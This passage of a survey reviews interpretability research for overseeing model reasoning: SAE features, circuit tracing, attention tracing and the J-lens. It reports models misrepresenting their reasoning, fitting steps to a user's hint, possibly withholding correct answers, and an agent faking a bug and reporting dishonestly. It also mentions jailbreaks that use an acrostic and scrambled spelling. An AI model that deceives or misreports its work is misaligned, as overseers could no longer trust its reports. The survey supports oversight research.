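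Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might pick up cue words instead of reasoning. Suppose that every reasoning passage contains the same cue, while the rest of the reasoning varies from passage to passage. They write the activation as

h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is the direction of the cue and a is its strength. The vector g is the varied content, a random mixture of k − 1 other directions, all at right angles. Its squared length is 1 on average, and b sets its size.

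They assume that the SAE already has the ideal dictionary, made of exactly these k directions, and ask which strengths give the lowest loss. Because the directions are at right angles, each strength can be worked out separately. If the activation extends a distance x along a direction, the best strength z minimizes

(x − z)² + λ|z|

For positive x, the slope of this expression is zero at z = x − λ/2. The penalty therefore reduces every strength by λ/2, or to zero if it started below λ/2. Negative values shrink towards zero in the same way.

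The cue loses λ/2 however many other directions there are. The varied content has a fixed total size, so the more directions it covers, the less of it lies along each one. The typical distance along one direction is b/√(k − 1), and the cut-off λ/2 is u times that distance, where

u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

The theorem states that the SAE keeps, on average, at most this share of the varied content, measured by squared length:

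√(2/π) × exp(−u²/2) / u

If b is 1 and λ is 0.5, the cut-off is 0.25. The bound falls quickly as the number of directions grows, and the exact share, which the proof also gives, is lower still:

| Directions of varied content (k − 1) | Typical distance along each | u | Bound on share kept | Exact share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 64 | 0.125 | 2 | 5% | 1.2% |
| 144 | 0.083 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

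The SAE outputs a cue of strength 1 at 0.75 in every row, so it keeps 56% of the cue's squared length. With 144 directions, the cue is the only active feature in about two-thirds of passages. A researcher who compared these passages with ordinary text would find the cue feature and might label it "reasoning".

The result depends on the varied content being spread evenly over all its directions. Each passage might instead use only four of the 144 directions, perhaps one for backtracking and another for checking a special case. With a distance of 0.5 along each, the total size is the same, but the SAE now keeps 25% of it. SAEs are built on the assumption that most concepts are absent most of the time, as in this second case. Unless reasoning breaks that assumption, which nobody has shown, the theorem doesn't explain why SAEs would miss reasoning. Ma and colleagues call their model stylized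 and use it to motivate the experiments. They prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of strengths, but neither proof covers how an SAE learns its dictionary.

### How much do the tests rule out?

The conditions for a genuine reasoning feature are strict, and many features with good labels might also fail them if someone searched as hard for counterexamples. The feature for words that start with S misses "short", yet it is clearly related to the letter S. A useful control would be to have Gemini search for counterexamples to features whose labels nobody disputes. If those features failed just as often, the result of zero out of 248 would reflect the search method more than a lack of reasoning features.

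Ma and colleagues used Galichin's SAE in some runs, but they selected features by Cohen's d, so they didn't test the 46 ReasonScore features as a group.

The tests also measure activations while a model reads reasoning that is already written, and a model can read a proof without checking it. A feature that helps the model solve problems might be inactive while the model reads someone else's solution, and these tests would then reject the feature or never select it. A model can also solve a problem without writing any steps. To detect such unverbalized reasoning, overseers need to know what is active while the model solves the problem.

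Some evidence suggests that "reasoning" features do more than promote cue words. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make two reasoning models adopt a chosen strategy, such as backtracking or checking an answer by another method. Steering with a single feature succeeded 76% of the time on AIME problems, according to AI judges, compared with 41% when they only made the strategy's keywords more likely. In one example, making "another" more likely led the model to write "another value" and continue as before, while steering with a feature led it to try a different approach.

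Fang and colleagues also applied steering to problems that a model had got wrong. Inserting "wait" after the wrong answer led DeepSeek's 8B model to correct 21% of its MATH-500 errors. When the team also steered with a feature for a strategy chosen to suit the problem, the model corrected 33%, so the word "wait" did not account for all of the benefit.

However, the main experiments steered at the last layer, where no later layers remain to process the change, so a feature can affect the reasoning only by changing which words the model writes and then reads back. It may promote a whole style of writing, which would be more effective than promoting a few keywords. Steering also worked well in one of the models from earlier layers after layer 20. But these experiments measure what a feature does when researchers activate it, while an overseer needs to know what it means when it activates on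 its own. ReasonScore was also poor at finding features that control reasoning, since only 33% of the features it selected in one model, and 27% in the other, could bring about a strategy.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, an October 2026 survey, accepts both that features labelled "reasoning" can change a model's strategy and that tests with cues and paraphrases can still cast doubt on the label.

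### Groups of features and longer passages

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning may be distributed over many features, which tests of single features would miss. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) looked for single features in a model that solves Sudoku puzzles, where no cue words can cause confusion. It compared 2,048 SAE features with properties of each cell, such as whether its digit already appeared in the same row. No feature's strongest correlation with a property was more than twice its second strongest. At least in this model, the rules of the puzzle did not correspond to separate features.

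Groups of features can have clear effects on a model's performance. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that removing nine features together cut a model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on a task it had to work out from examples in its prompt. Removing nine other features that were about as active left accuracy at 93.6% on average. This is strong evidence that the first nine features matter to the task as a group, though such tasks need not involve several steps of reasoning.

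We can know that a group of features matters without knowing what it does. When *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) suppressed leading "reasoning" features one at a time, the model also became much worse at producing formal output, so the same features seem to support both the reasoning and its format.

Another approach is to train the SAE on longer pieces of text, so that a single word has less influence. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) represents each reasoning step with one set of feature activations. In its case studies, changing features that several steps shared altered the wording, while swapping features unique to a step altered the order of operations or the approach. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this pattern holds.

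In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) averaged activations over whole sentences and used SAEs with only 5 to 15 features, each standing for a type of reasoning step. When they retrained one of these SAEs with different seeds, 93% of its features matched, far more than in large SAEs. They then let a base model write solutions. Wherever a reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, they used the reasoning model's SAE to pick a type of step and steered the base model towards it.

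Steering the base model closed about 76% of the gap in maths scores between it and reasoning models trained by trial and error, but only 11% for models trained to imitate another model's solutions. The first result suggests that a few broad categories capture something real about how those models reason. But Venhoff and colleagues trained separate vectors for steering instead of using the SAE's own directions, because the directions that explain variation may not be the ones that cause behaviour. The method also relied on the reasoning model at every token to determine when to steer the base model.

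Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) addressed Ma's objection in *Beyond Token Scale*. They trained SAEs on activations averaged over 32 to 512 tokens and chose one feature for backtracking. They then had an AI model rewrite passages to remove words such as "wait" while still describing a change of plan. Their feature detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while the features from two ordinary SAEs detected under 5%. Each detector was set to flag at most 5% of unrelated text, so the ordinary features did no better than they would on text without backtracking.

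The test was especially hard for the ordinary SAEs because the rewriting removed the words that had activated their features. Wang and colleagues removed them deliberately, since real passages may lack those words too. Their result shows that an SAE feature can recognize a kind of reasoning without its usual vocabulary, though it missed a third of the cases. An overseer could use such a feature to find passages where a model changes its plan, but would still have to work out which step changed and why, because the feature summarizes a whole stretch of text.

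## Can features be joined into a trace of a reasoning step?

To find out why a model changed its plan, researchers have to trace how features influence other features, from the prompt to the answer. Anthropic published a method for doing this, called circuit tracing, in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

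The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. The graph is a claim about causes, unlike a list of active concepts. It may still not show who does what to whom, whether a concept is a goal or a belief, or whether another explanation fits equally well.

### How circuit tracing works

Each layer of a language model has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, uses many neurons to process the information at each token. Because neurons are nonlinear, one feature's effect on another through an MLP depends on what else is active. Circuit tracing avoids this problem by replacing the MLPs.

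The replacement is a transcoder. It is built like a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding the activation it receives, it takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. Its features therefore stand in for a step of computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already used transcoders to study circuits in GPT-2 small. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

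a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D₁,ℓ a₁ + D₂,ℓ a₂ + … + D_ℓ,ℓ a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the running activation at layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. Each matrix D holds the directions that one layer's features write to another layer. JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token.

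A model that runs on transcoders alone doesn't match the original closely enough. The best such replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. Researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they want to explain. It corrects the transcoders' errors by adding error nodes, which nobody can interpret. It also fixes the attention patterns, which set how much information each token takes from earlier ones, to those of the original model. The output then matches the original exactly on that prompt. But this match is no evidence that the features are right, because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the error nodes absorb everything the transcoders miss.

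With these changes, the input to each feature is a simple sum. A source feature s contributes this much to a target t:

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's strength and w is a weight that stays fixed for that prompt. Suppose that a feature for saying "Austin" receives 4 from a Texas feature, 2 from a feature for saying a capital, 1 directly from a Dallas feature and 1 from error nodes. Half of its input of 8 comes from Texas. If Dallas supplies 60% of the Texas feature's own input, the path from Dallas through Texas accounts for 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, of the input to "Austin". The direct edge from Dallas adds another 12.5%.

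Adding up all the paths gives each node's influence on the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They then group features by hand when they play the same role on that prompt.

The graph is still only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers steer groups of features in that model and check whether the other features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

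### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, first identifying Texas as the state and then recalling its capital, or it may have memorized the answer from a similar sentence.

In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, while features for the word "capital" activate features for saying a capital. Both routes lead to features for saying "Austin". When the team suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they instead suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model wrote something that wasn't a capital.

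The team then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, though some required activating the new features more strongly.

This is good evidence that the Texas step affects the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the features belong to the transcoder, but the answer "Sacramento" comes from the original model. If the transcoder had misrepresented the computation, the predicted effect would probably not have appeared.

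The swap is also evidence against pure memorization, since a California feature would not change the answer of a model that had only memorized the sentence. But the graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to "Austin", and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning and a shortcut operate side by side. The example is a weaker test of binding. California replaced Texas as the state whose capital the model should name, but the prompt involved only one state, so the model never had to keep two states apart. Whether the model held Texas as a belief or a goal hardly matters when it is recalling a fact.

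### Addition, and how the model says it adds

When Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph has two main routes, one for the sum's rough size and one for its last digit. In the first, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. In the second, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leads to features for a sum ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

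Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to explain its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before, with no sign of carrying. The researchers think the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process. The case shows that a model's report about itself can be wrong. It is weaker evidence about chains of thought, because Haiku gave this explanation only after it had answered.

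The account of the mechanism itself is unusually well supported. Researchers can run every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot when each feature is active, so they depend less on labels. There is also a mathematical reason to expect an intermediate step like the one for 6 and 9. Suppose a feature's input is one term for the first number plus one for the second, and the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The inputs for those two sums have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature must also be active for at least one of these, and neither adds up to 5. No feature can therefore detect all the sums of 5, and only those, in a single step. This limit applies to the model's neurons as well as to the transcoder.

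The same feature for 6 and 9 was active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year, 1995, from the volume number and the journal's age. Replacing the feature with one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. An explanation that correctly predicts a case so unlike the original examples is less likely to be one of many that merely fit those examples.

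When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final digit of 6, the model answered 98, as if it were adding 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final digit of 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. They also admit that they made many labelling mistakes when they relied on ordinary text, such as labelling the "6 plus 9" feature as one for any sum ending in 5. They expect features to be much harder to label correctly for something like refusal, where nobody can plot every case.

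### Working backwards from a target

In another test, Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, and multiply it by 5. In the prompt, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote out its steps and gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the final answer 4.

According to the graph, the 0.8 came from dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" made the model less likely to write 0.8. Whenever Lindsey and colleagues changed the suggested answer, the model changed its written steps to reach it. The model could do another problem, the square root of 0.64. For that problem, the graph ran through the square root of 64, and the model answered correctly whatever the user suggested.

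The graph therefore shows where the intermediate number came from, which the chain of thought misrepresented, but not why the model relied on the hint. Lindsey and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. The model may have been trying to agree with the user, or it may have treated the user's work as the best available evidence about a number it couldn't calculate. An overseer would want to know which, since the first is a tendency to flatter and the second is closer to ordinary trust. The researchers also already had a good idea of what they would find, so the test was easier than an audit would be.

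The team's study of poetry gives better evidence of a goal. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. When the team suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. The team also inserted a planned word into 25 other poems, and 70% of the time the model ended its line with that word and rewrote the rest of the line to fit.

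The model uses the planned word much like a goal. But the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. In the rest, either the transcoder missed the features or the model hadn't planned. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) later used circuit tracing to study planning and concluded that it emerges as models grow.

### The missing attention computation

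The graphs can't explain the use of the hint because circuit tracing copies the attention patterns from the original model. It can show what information moved between tokens, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues found that this made their graphs essentially useless for many prompts. For example, when Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph attributes the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

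Attention also matters for combining concepts, as one attempt to get around Haiku's safeguards shows. The prompt spelled out "BOMB" in the initials of other words and asked how to make one. Haiku wrote the word and started to give instructions, then refused in the next sentence. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that it had represented both the bomb and the request for instructions without combining them. When they activated a feature for making a bomb at the word "BOMB", the model could refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general never raised the chance of refusal above 6%. The experiment worked only when the team let the attention patterns change, which the standard method doesn't allow.

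Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to explain attention patterns and added the results to attribution graphs. An attention head is a unit that scores how much one token should draw on another. The score depends on features at both tokens, so it can be split up into pairs:

score ≈ Σ aᵢ bⱼ mᵢⱼ

where aᵢ is the strength of a feature at the token seeking information (the query side), bⱼ is the strength of a feature at the token that might supply it (the key side), and mᵢⱼ is how strongly that head responds to the pair. The drawback is the number of pairs. With 235 features active at each token, there could be about 55,000 for every head and every two tokens.

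Other researchers have tried to simplify attention itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further so that its attention heads make fewer connections. It reports that accounting for 90% of the attention behind an edge in the graph then took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. This helps only with models that someone is willing to retrain. Anthropic has also experimented with multitoken transcoders, which include their own attention step. In May 2026 it released *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a tool for inspecting what single heads do.

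### Answers that a model withholds

A study of withheld answers depended on this work on attention. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025), Purvi Goel and three colleagues gave Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each. Haiku got all of them right, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they preceded each question with a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer.

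The team considered three explanations: the model might no longer represent the right answer as correct, it might select the right answer and reverse it later, or something might stop it from selecting the right answer. They tested the first using a feature that normally marks correct answers. The feature was weaker after the harmful statements, but it still favoured the right answer in all but 7% of cases. The second explanation failed because the heads that normally pick out the correct answer often attended to the wrong one.

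The evidence supports the third explanation. The team found a feature that is active when a model detects harm and offers an alternative, and named it "refuse and redirect". In the answer-selecting heads, this feature on the query side combines with harm-detection features on the key side to lower the attention score. In one such head, the effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. Suppressing the feature restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads had the same result, so the gain probably didn't come from disabling refusal in general.

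Haiku's score of 48.1% is some evidence against a deliberate plan to give false answers. A model that always chose the wrong answer to mislead people would score close to 0%, while one that guessed would score about 50%. The score also fits the team's finding that refusal interferes with answer selection, so that both answers receive similar attention. However, a model could hide what it knows by answering at random.

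The evidence is stronger for the features' causal role than for the model's attitude. Goel and colleagues reasonably use the "correct answer" feature as a stand-in for what the model believes, because the same feature guides its answers in normal conditions. But no feature they describe represents an aim to mislead. The explanation is also incomplete. If harm detection lowers attention to the correct answer, suppressing harm detection on that answer should raise accuracy, but it didn't do so consistently. Increasing harm detection on the wrong answer, however, raised accuracy to 81%. The team thinks the model may spread its assessment of harm over many features, and found that unexplained error terms also interact with the refusal feature. Anthropic presents the study as preliminary.

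### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model did.

Part of the rest is in the error nodes, which researchers can't read. Haiku's largest transcoder has a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%. A graph's replacement score measures the effect of such errors as the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. Ameisen and colleagues report a score of 0.61 for one prompt in the 18-layer model, so 39% of the influence passed through error nodes. The score was 0.80 on a more lenient measure, which gives partial credit when most of a node's input is explained.

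Unusual prompts can be much harder to trace. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, Haiku refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from. People who want to get around a model's safeguards often write strange prompts, so an overseer may lack an explanation in the cases where one is most needed.

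Graphs also show only active features by default. In Haiku, features for "can't answer" are active unless the model recognizes a name, and a familiar name can suppress them even when the model doesn't know the answer. The model then gives a false answer because those features are inactive, so a default graph leaves out the cause. Researchers found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", but they could do so only because they already suspected what to look for.

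The diagrams that people read are even smaller. Shi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which about 100 features explained most of a small model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, but the circuits the researchers interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness score of only 0.21.

Interventions make up for some of this, but they are coarse. The researchers usually change several features at once, by more than would occur naturally, and report the range of layers where the effect is largest. The test guarantees some effects on features by design, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's answer. Across many pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature. When the team made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, the results were fairly similar one layer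 later but diverged substantially over more layers, so the method is less reliable for long chains of steps than for short ones.

### The right output by a different mechanism

Even a transcoder with no error could mislead people. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) built a simple case. The original network computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two neurons per number:

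|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned these same two parts. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a new feature that is active on p and outputs all of p at once. This lowers the sparsity penalty because one feature is active instead of three, but the original network has no such mechanism.

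For example, the new feature's strength could be ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). On p the strength is 1, and the feature correctly gives 1 for each of the first three outputs. If x₃ drops to 0.5, only the third output of the original network falls to 0.5. The new feature's strength also falls to 0.5, so on its own it would reduce all three outputs. Someone reading the transcoder would think that the first output depends on the third input.

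Olah largely removed the false feature by also training the transcoder to match the original network's responses to small changes in input. He warns that an exact match may not be desirable in real models, because superposition blurs those responses.

Cross-layer transcoders have a further weakness. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a small logical network whose steps are known, and finds that the transcoder can replace a chain of steps with several one-step shortcuts. The sparsity penalty encourages these shortcuts. Suppose an early feature writes a vector of length 1, and a later feature reads the result and writes another vector of length 1 to a later layer. Anthropic's penalty grows with the length of all the vectors a feature writes, concatenated into one. The two features have a total length of 2, but a single early feature that writes both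 vectors has a length of √2, or about 1.41, so skipping the intermediate step lowers the penalty.

The direct edge from Dallas to "Austin" in the graph could therefore be a real shortcut in Haiku or one that the transcoder introduced. The bias would tend to hide a Texas step rather than invent one, so it gives no reason to doubt that step. The bias is more worrying when a graph contains no intermediate reasoning, because an overseer might conclude that a model had memorized an answer that it had worked out. The same paper found cases in real language models where cross-layer transcoders and ordinary ones, which cover one layer each, implied sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

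Tracing neurons instead of transcoder features would avoid an invented mechanism of this kind, since neurons are part of the model. But the two may be more similar than they seem. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are essentially neurons. It also argues that researchers should judge a replacement by how well the whole model performs with it, and by whether changes to it have the same effects as changes to the original. Low error at each layer doesn't guarantee either.

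### From one token to a chain of thought

In May 2025 Anthropic released software that lets others trace circuits in models with downloadable weights, and researchers have since applied the method to models other than Claude. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma 3 4B, which takes pictures as well as text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to models that generate images. According to a review on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, current tools are imperfect but good enough to answer many important questions.

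Improvements to the transcoders have been modest. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) presents a cross-layer transcoder that divides a fixed total of active features among its layers depending on the input. On 100 prompts, its replacement score was 0.04 higher than a version with the same total but a separate limit for each layer.

A bigger obstacle for oversight is that each graph explains only one token. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person usually needs one to two hours to get a clear overall picture from a graph, when the method works. At one hour per token, a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens would take 1,000 hours. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and labelling, and traces neurons instead of transcoder features. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reduces the work by including only features for what changed when a base model became a reasoning model. This could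 help isolate what reasoning training added, but the features don't cover reasoning the base model could already do.

Two other projects use graphs to check written reasoning. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens and combines the results into a graph for each sentence, to find places where the text doesn't match the computation. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) looks for structural differences between the graphs of sound and faulty steps. A classifier could use such differences without anyone labelling the features, which would make it practical for long texts. It would only flag a step as likely to be wrong, so a person would still have to read the graph to learn what the model had done.

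## Can a model's unspoken reasoning be read as words?

In 2026, Anthropic published two methods that turn a single activation into words, which makes their output quicker to read than attribution graphs. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, lists words that the activation makes the model more likely to write later. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, writes a few short paragraphs about the activation. Both are meant to reveal reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Overseers need such methods more as models' written reasoning becomes harder to monitor.

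### How the J-lens works

A language model uses a fixed matrix, W_U, to convert its final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, applies the same matrix to activations from layers before the last. This often works in late layers, but earlier layers encode concepts differently, so the words it gives there tend to be meaningless.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrected for the difference by measuring how an activation affects the rest of the network. If researchers slightly change an activation h at layer ℓ and token t, the final activations at that token and later ones also change. For a very small change, a matrix called the Jacobian describes the effect. The team computed Jacobians on 1,000 passages of text and averaged them over the passages, the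 tokens t, and the tokens t′ at or after t:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

To read an activation, they let this one matrix stand in for all the remaining layers:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens.

Averaging over contexts separates the concept in an activation from how the model uses it in one context. Suppose that strengthening a certain direction raises the score for "France" by 2 in three passages, which are about capitals, languages and money. It also raises the score for "Paris" by 3 in only the first passage, "French" by 3 in only the second, and "euro" by 3 in only the third. On average, "France" gains 2 and the other words gain 1 each, so the lens labels the direction "France".

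Including later tokens also matters because a lens that considered only the next word could miss facts the model retrieves for later use. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, gives the example of a model reading the name "Michael Jordan". The model retrieves "basketball" immediately in case the fact is needed later, although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word.

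An earlier method, the tuned lens, instead trains a map at each layer to predict the model's output. On a question whose answer was "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from about 38% of the way through the network. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red", so it also showed the intermediate step.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers and give the next word in the last few. Gurnee and colleagues call the layers in between the workspace. In one test, they told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven", although the model wrote only the sentence.

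### Swapping one concept for another

A word could appear in the lens without affecting the answer, just as the gender neuron was not used by any later part of the network. Gurnee and colleagues tested for an effect by swapping concepts. Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens direction at each layer. The team measured how far an activation extended along two of these directions, exchanged the two values, and left the rest of the activation unchanged.

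Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The lens shows "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer to 6. In a rhyming couplet, swapping the planned last word "fight" for "light" also changed the word before it from "coming" to "morning".

On 50 two-step questions, swapping the unspoken middle step for another produced the answer that fit the new step 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

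The swaps might work even if the model takes only one step. In the review's example, a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could add a general "Frenchness" to a general "capital city" and arrive at Paris without identifying France first. Swapping "France" would then work only because it also swapped the Frenchness, and swapping "Paris" should work just as well in the same layers. But in Sonnet 4.5, swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. In Qwen 3.6 27B, however, the reviewer found prompts on which the two swaps worked about equally well, so models may answer some seemingly two-step questions in one step.

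Arithmetic gives clearer evidence of a sequence. When Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21 first, then 42 at a later layer, and 49 only in the final layers. The team also copied activations between runs at different depths, and the layers where this affected the answer matched those where the lens showed each number.

The swaps are less reliable across a wider range of questions. If "France" has a single direction that the whole network uses, swapping it for "China" should change the answers to questions about the capital, the language and the continent. That swap did change them, but across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had shown only weakly before the swap. Swaps of number words failed especially often, perhaps because the model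 computes with small numbers in some other form.

### A small part of the activation

Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for all the combinations of a few J-lens directions. About 25 of these directions are typically active at once. Together they explain at most 10 percentage points more of the variation in the activations than the same number of random directions would. This would be a very poor reconstruction by the standard researchers apply to SAEs.

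Yet this small part strongly affects the answers to two-step questions. To show this, the team first found a direction for each middle step without using the lens. For example, they found the direction for China by averaging activations from prompts that implied China in different ways, then subtracting the average for all the middle steps. They then split each direction into a J-space part, which held 10 to 15% of its variation, and a remainder.

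| What the team swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-space part | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder worked mostly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space. A method can therefore find parts that matter even if its reconstruction score is very low.

The 25 directions also overstate how much the model has in mind. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, point out that many of the words may describe one object or scene. When the model read lists of unrelated words, the lens showed about six of them at any point across all the workspace layers, and only one or two at a single layer. When the words were all animals, the lens showed nearly the whole category after a few words, including animals that came later in the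 list. An overseer who sees "whale" in the lens therefore can't infer that the model is thinking about whales in particular.

### Tasks that bypass the workspace

The model doesn't use the J-space for everything. Gurnee and colleagues gave it passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
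| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence inserted in the passage | Detected | Detected |

The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, but only the first three depended on it. *J-Space*, a Hugging Face post that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the model has at least two routes for using the same fact, one for routine language processing and another for explicit reports and flexible reasoning.

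In another case, the model had to track the length of each line to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, but no numbers appeared in the lens while it did this. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break either. When the team asked for the length of a line, the numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model had the information both times, but the lens showed it only when the model had to report it or compute with it.

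The team then removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to write. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment judgments and finding an answer in a passage. The model became worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at summarizing, translating and writing sonnets. Its performance on school maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly.

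Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise keep in the J-space. If so, overseers can use the J-lens to read some of the reasoning they lose when a model stops writing its steps down.

A training experiment gives further evidence that what a model is disposed to say affects what it does. The team added a request to pause and reflect to unfinished tasks, and trained Haiku 4.5 only on reflections that applied Anthropic's principles. They then tested it without that request. In cases where an agent had faked a software bug, the average dishonesty of the model's progress reports fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared in the lens, and removing 176 directions for such words raised the score to 0.22. Removing them from the original model made no difference. On a second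 test of deception, removing such directions reversed only part of the gain. According to the review, the experiment isn't much evidence for the J-lens in particular, because researchers could also have thought of it using other theories.

### Replications and improved lenses

The reviewer reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B and is persuaded that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens usefully approximates it. But the reviewer expects the lens to miss some important concepts and produce many false positives, and therefore recommends using it to suggest explanations that other methods can test.

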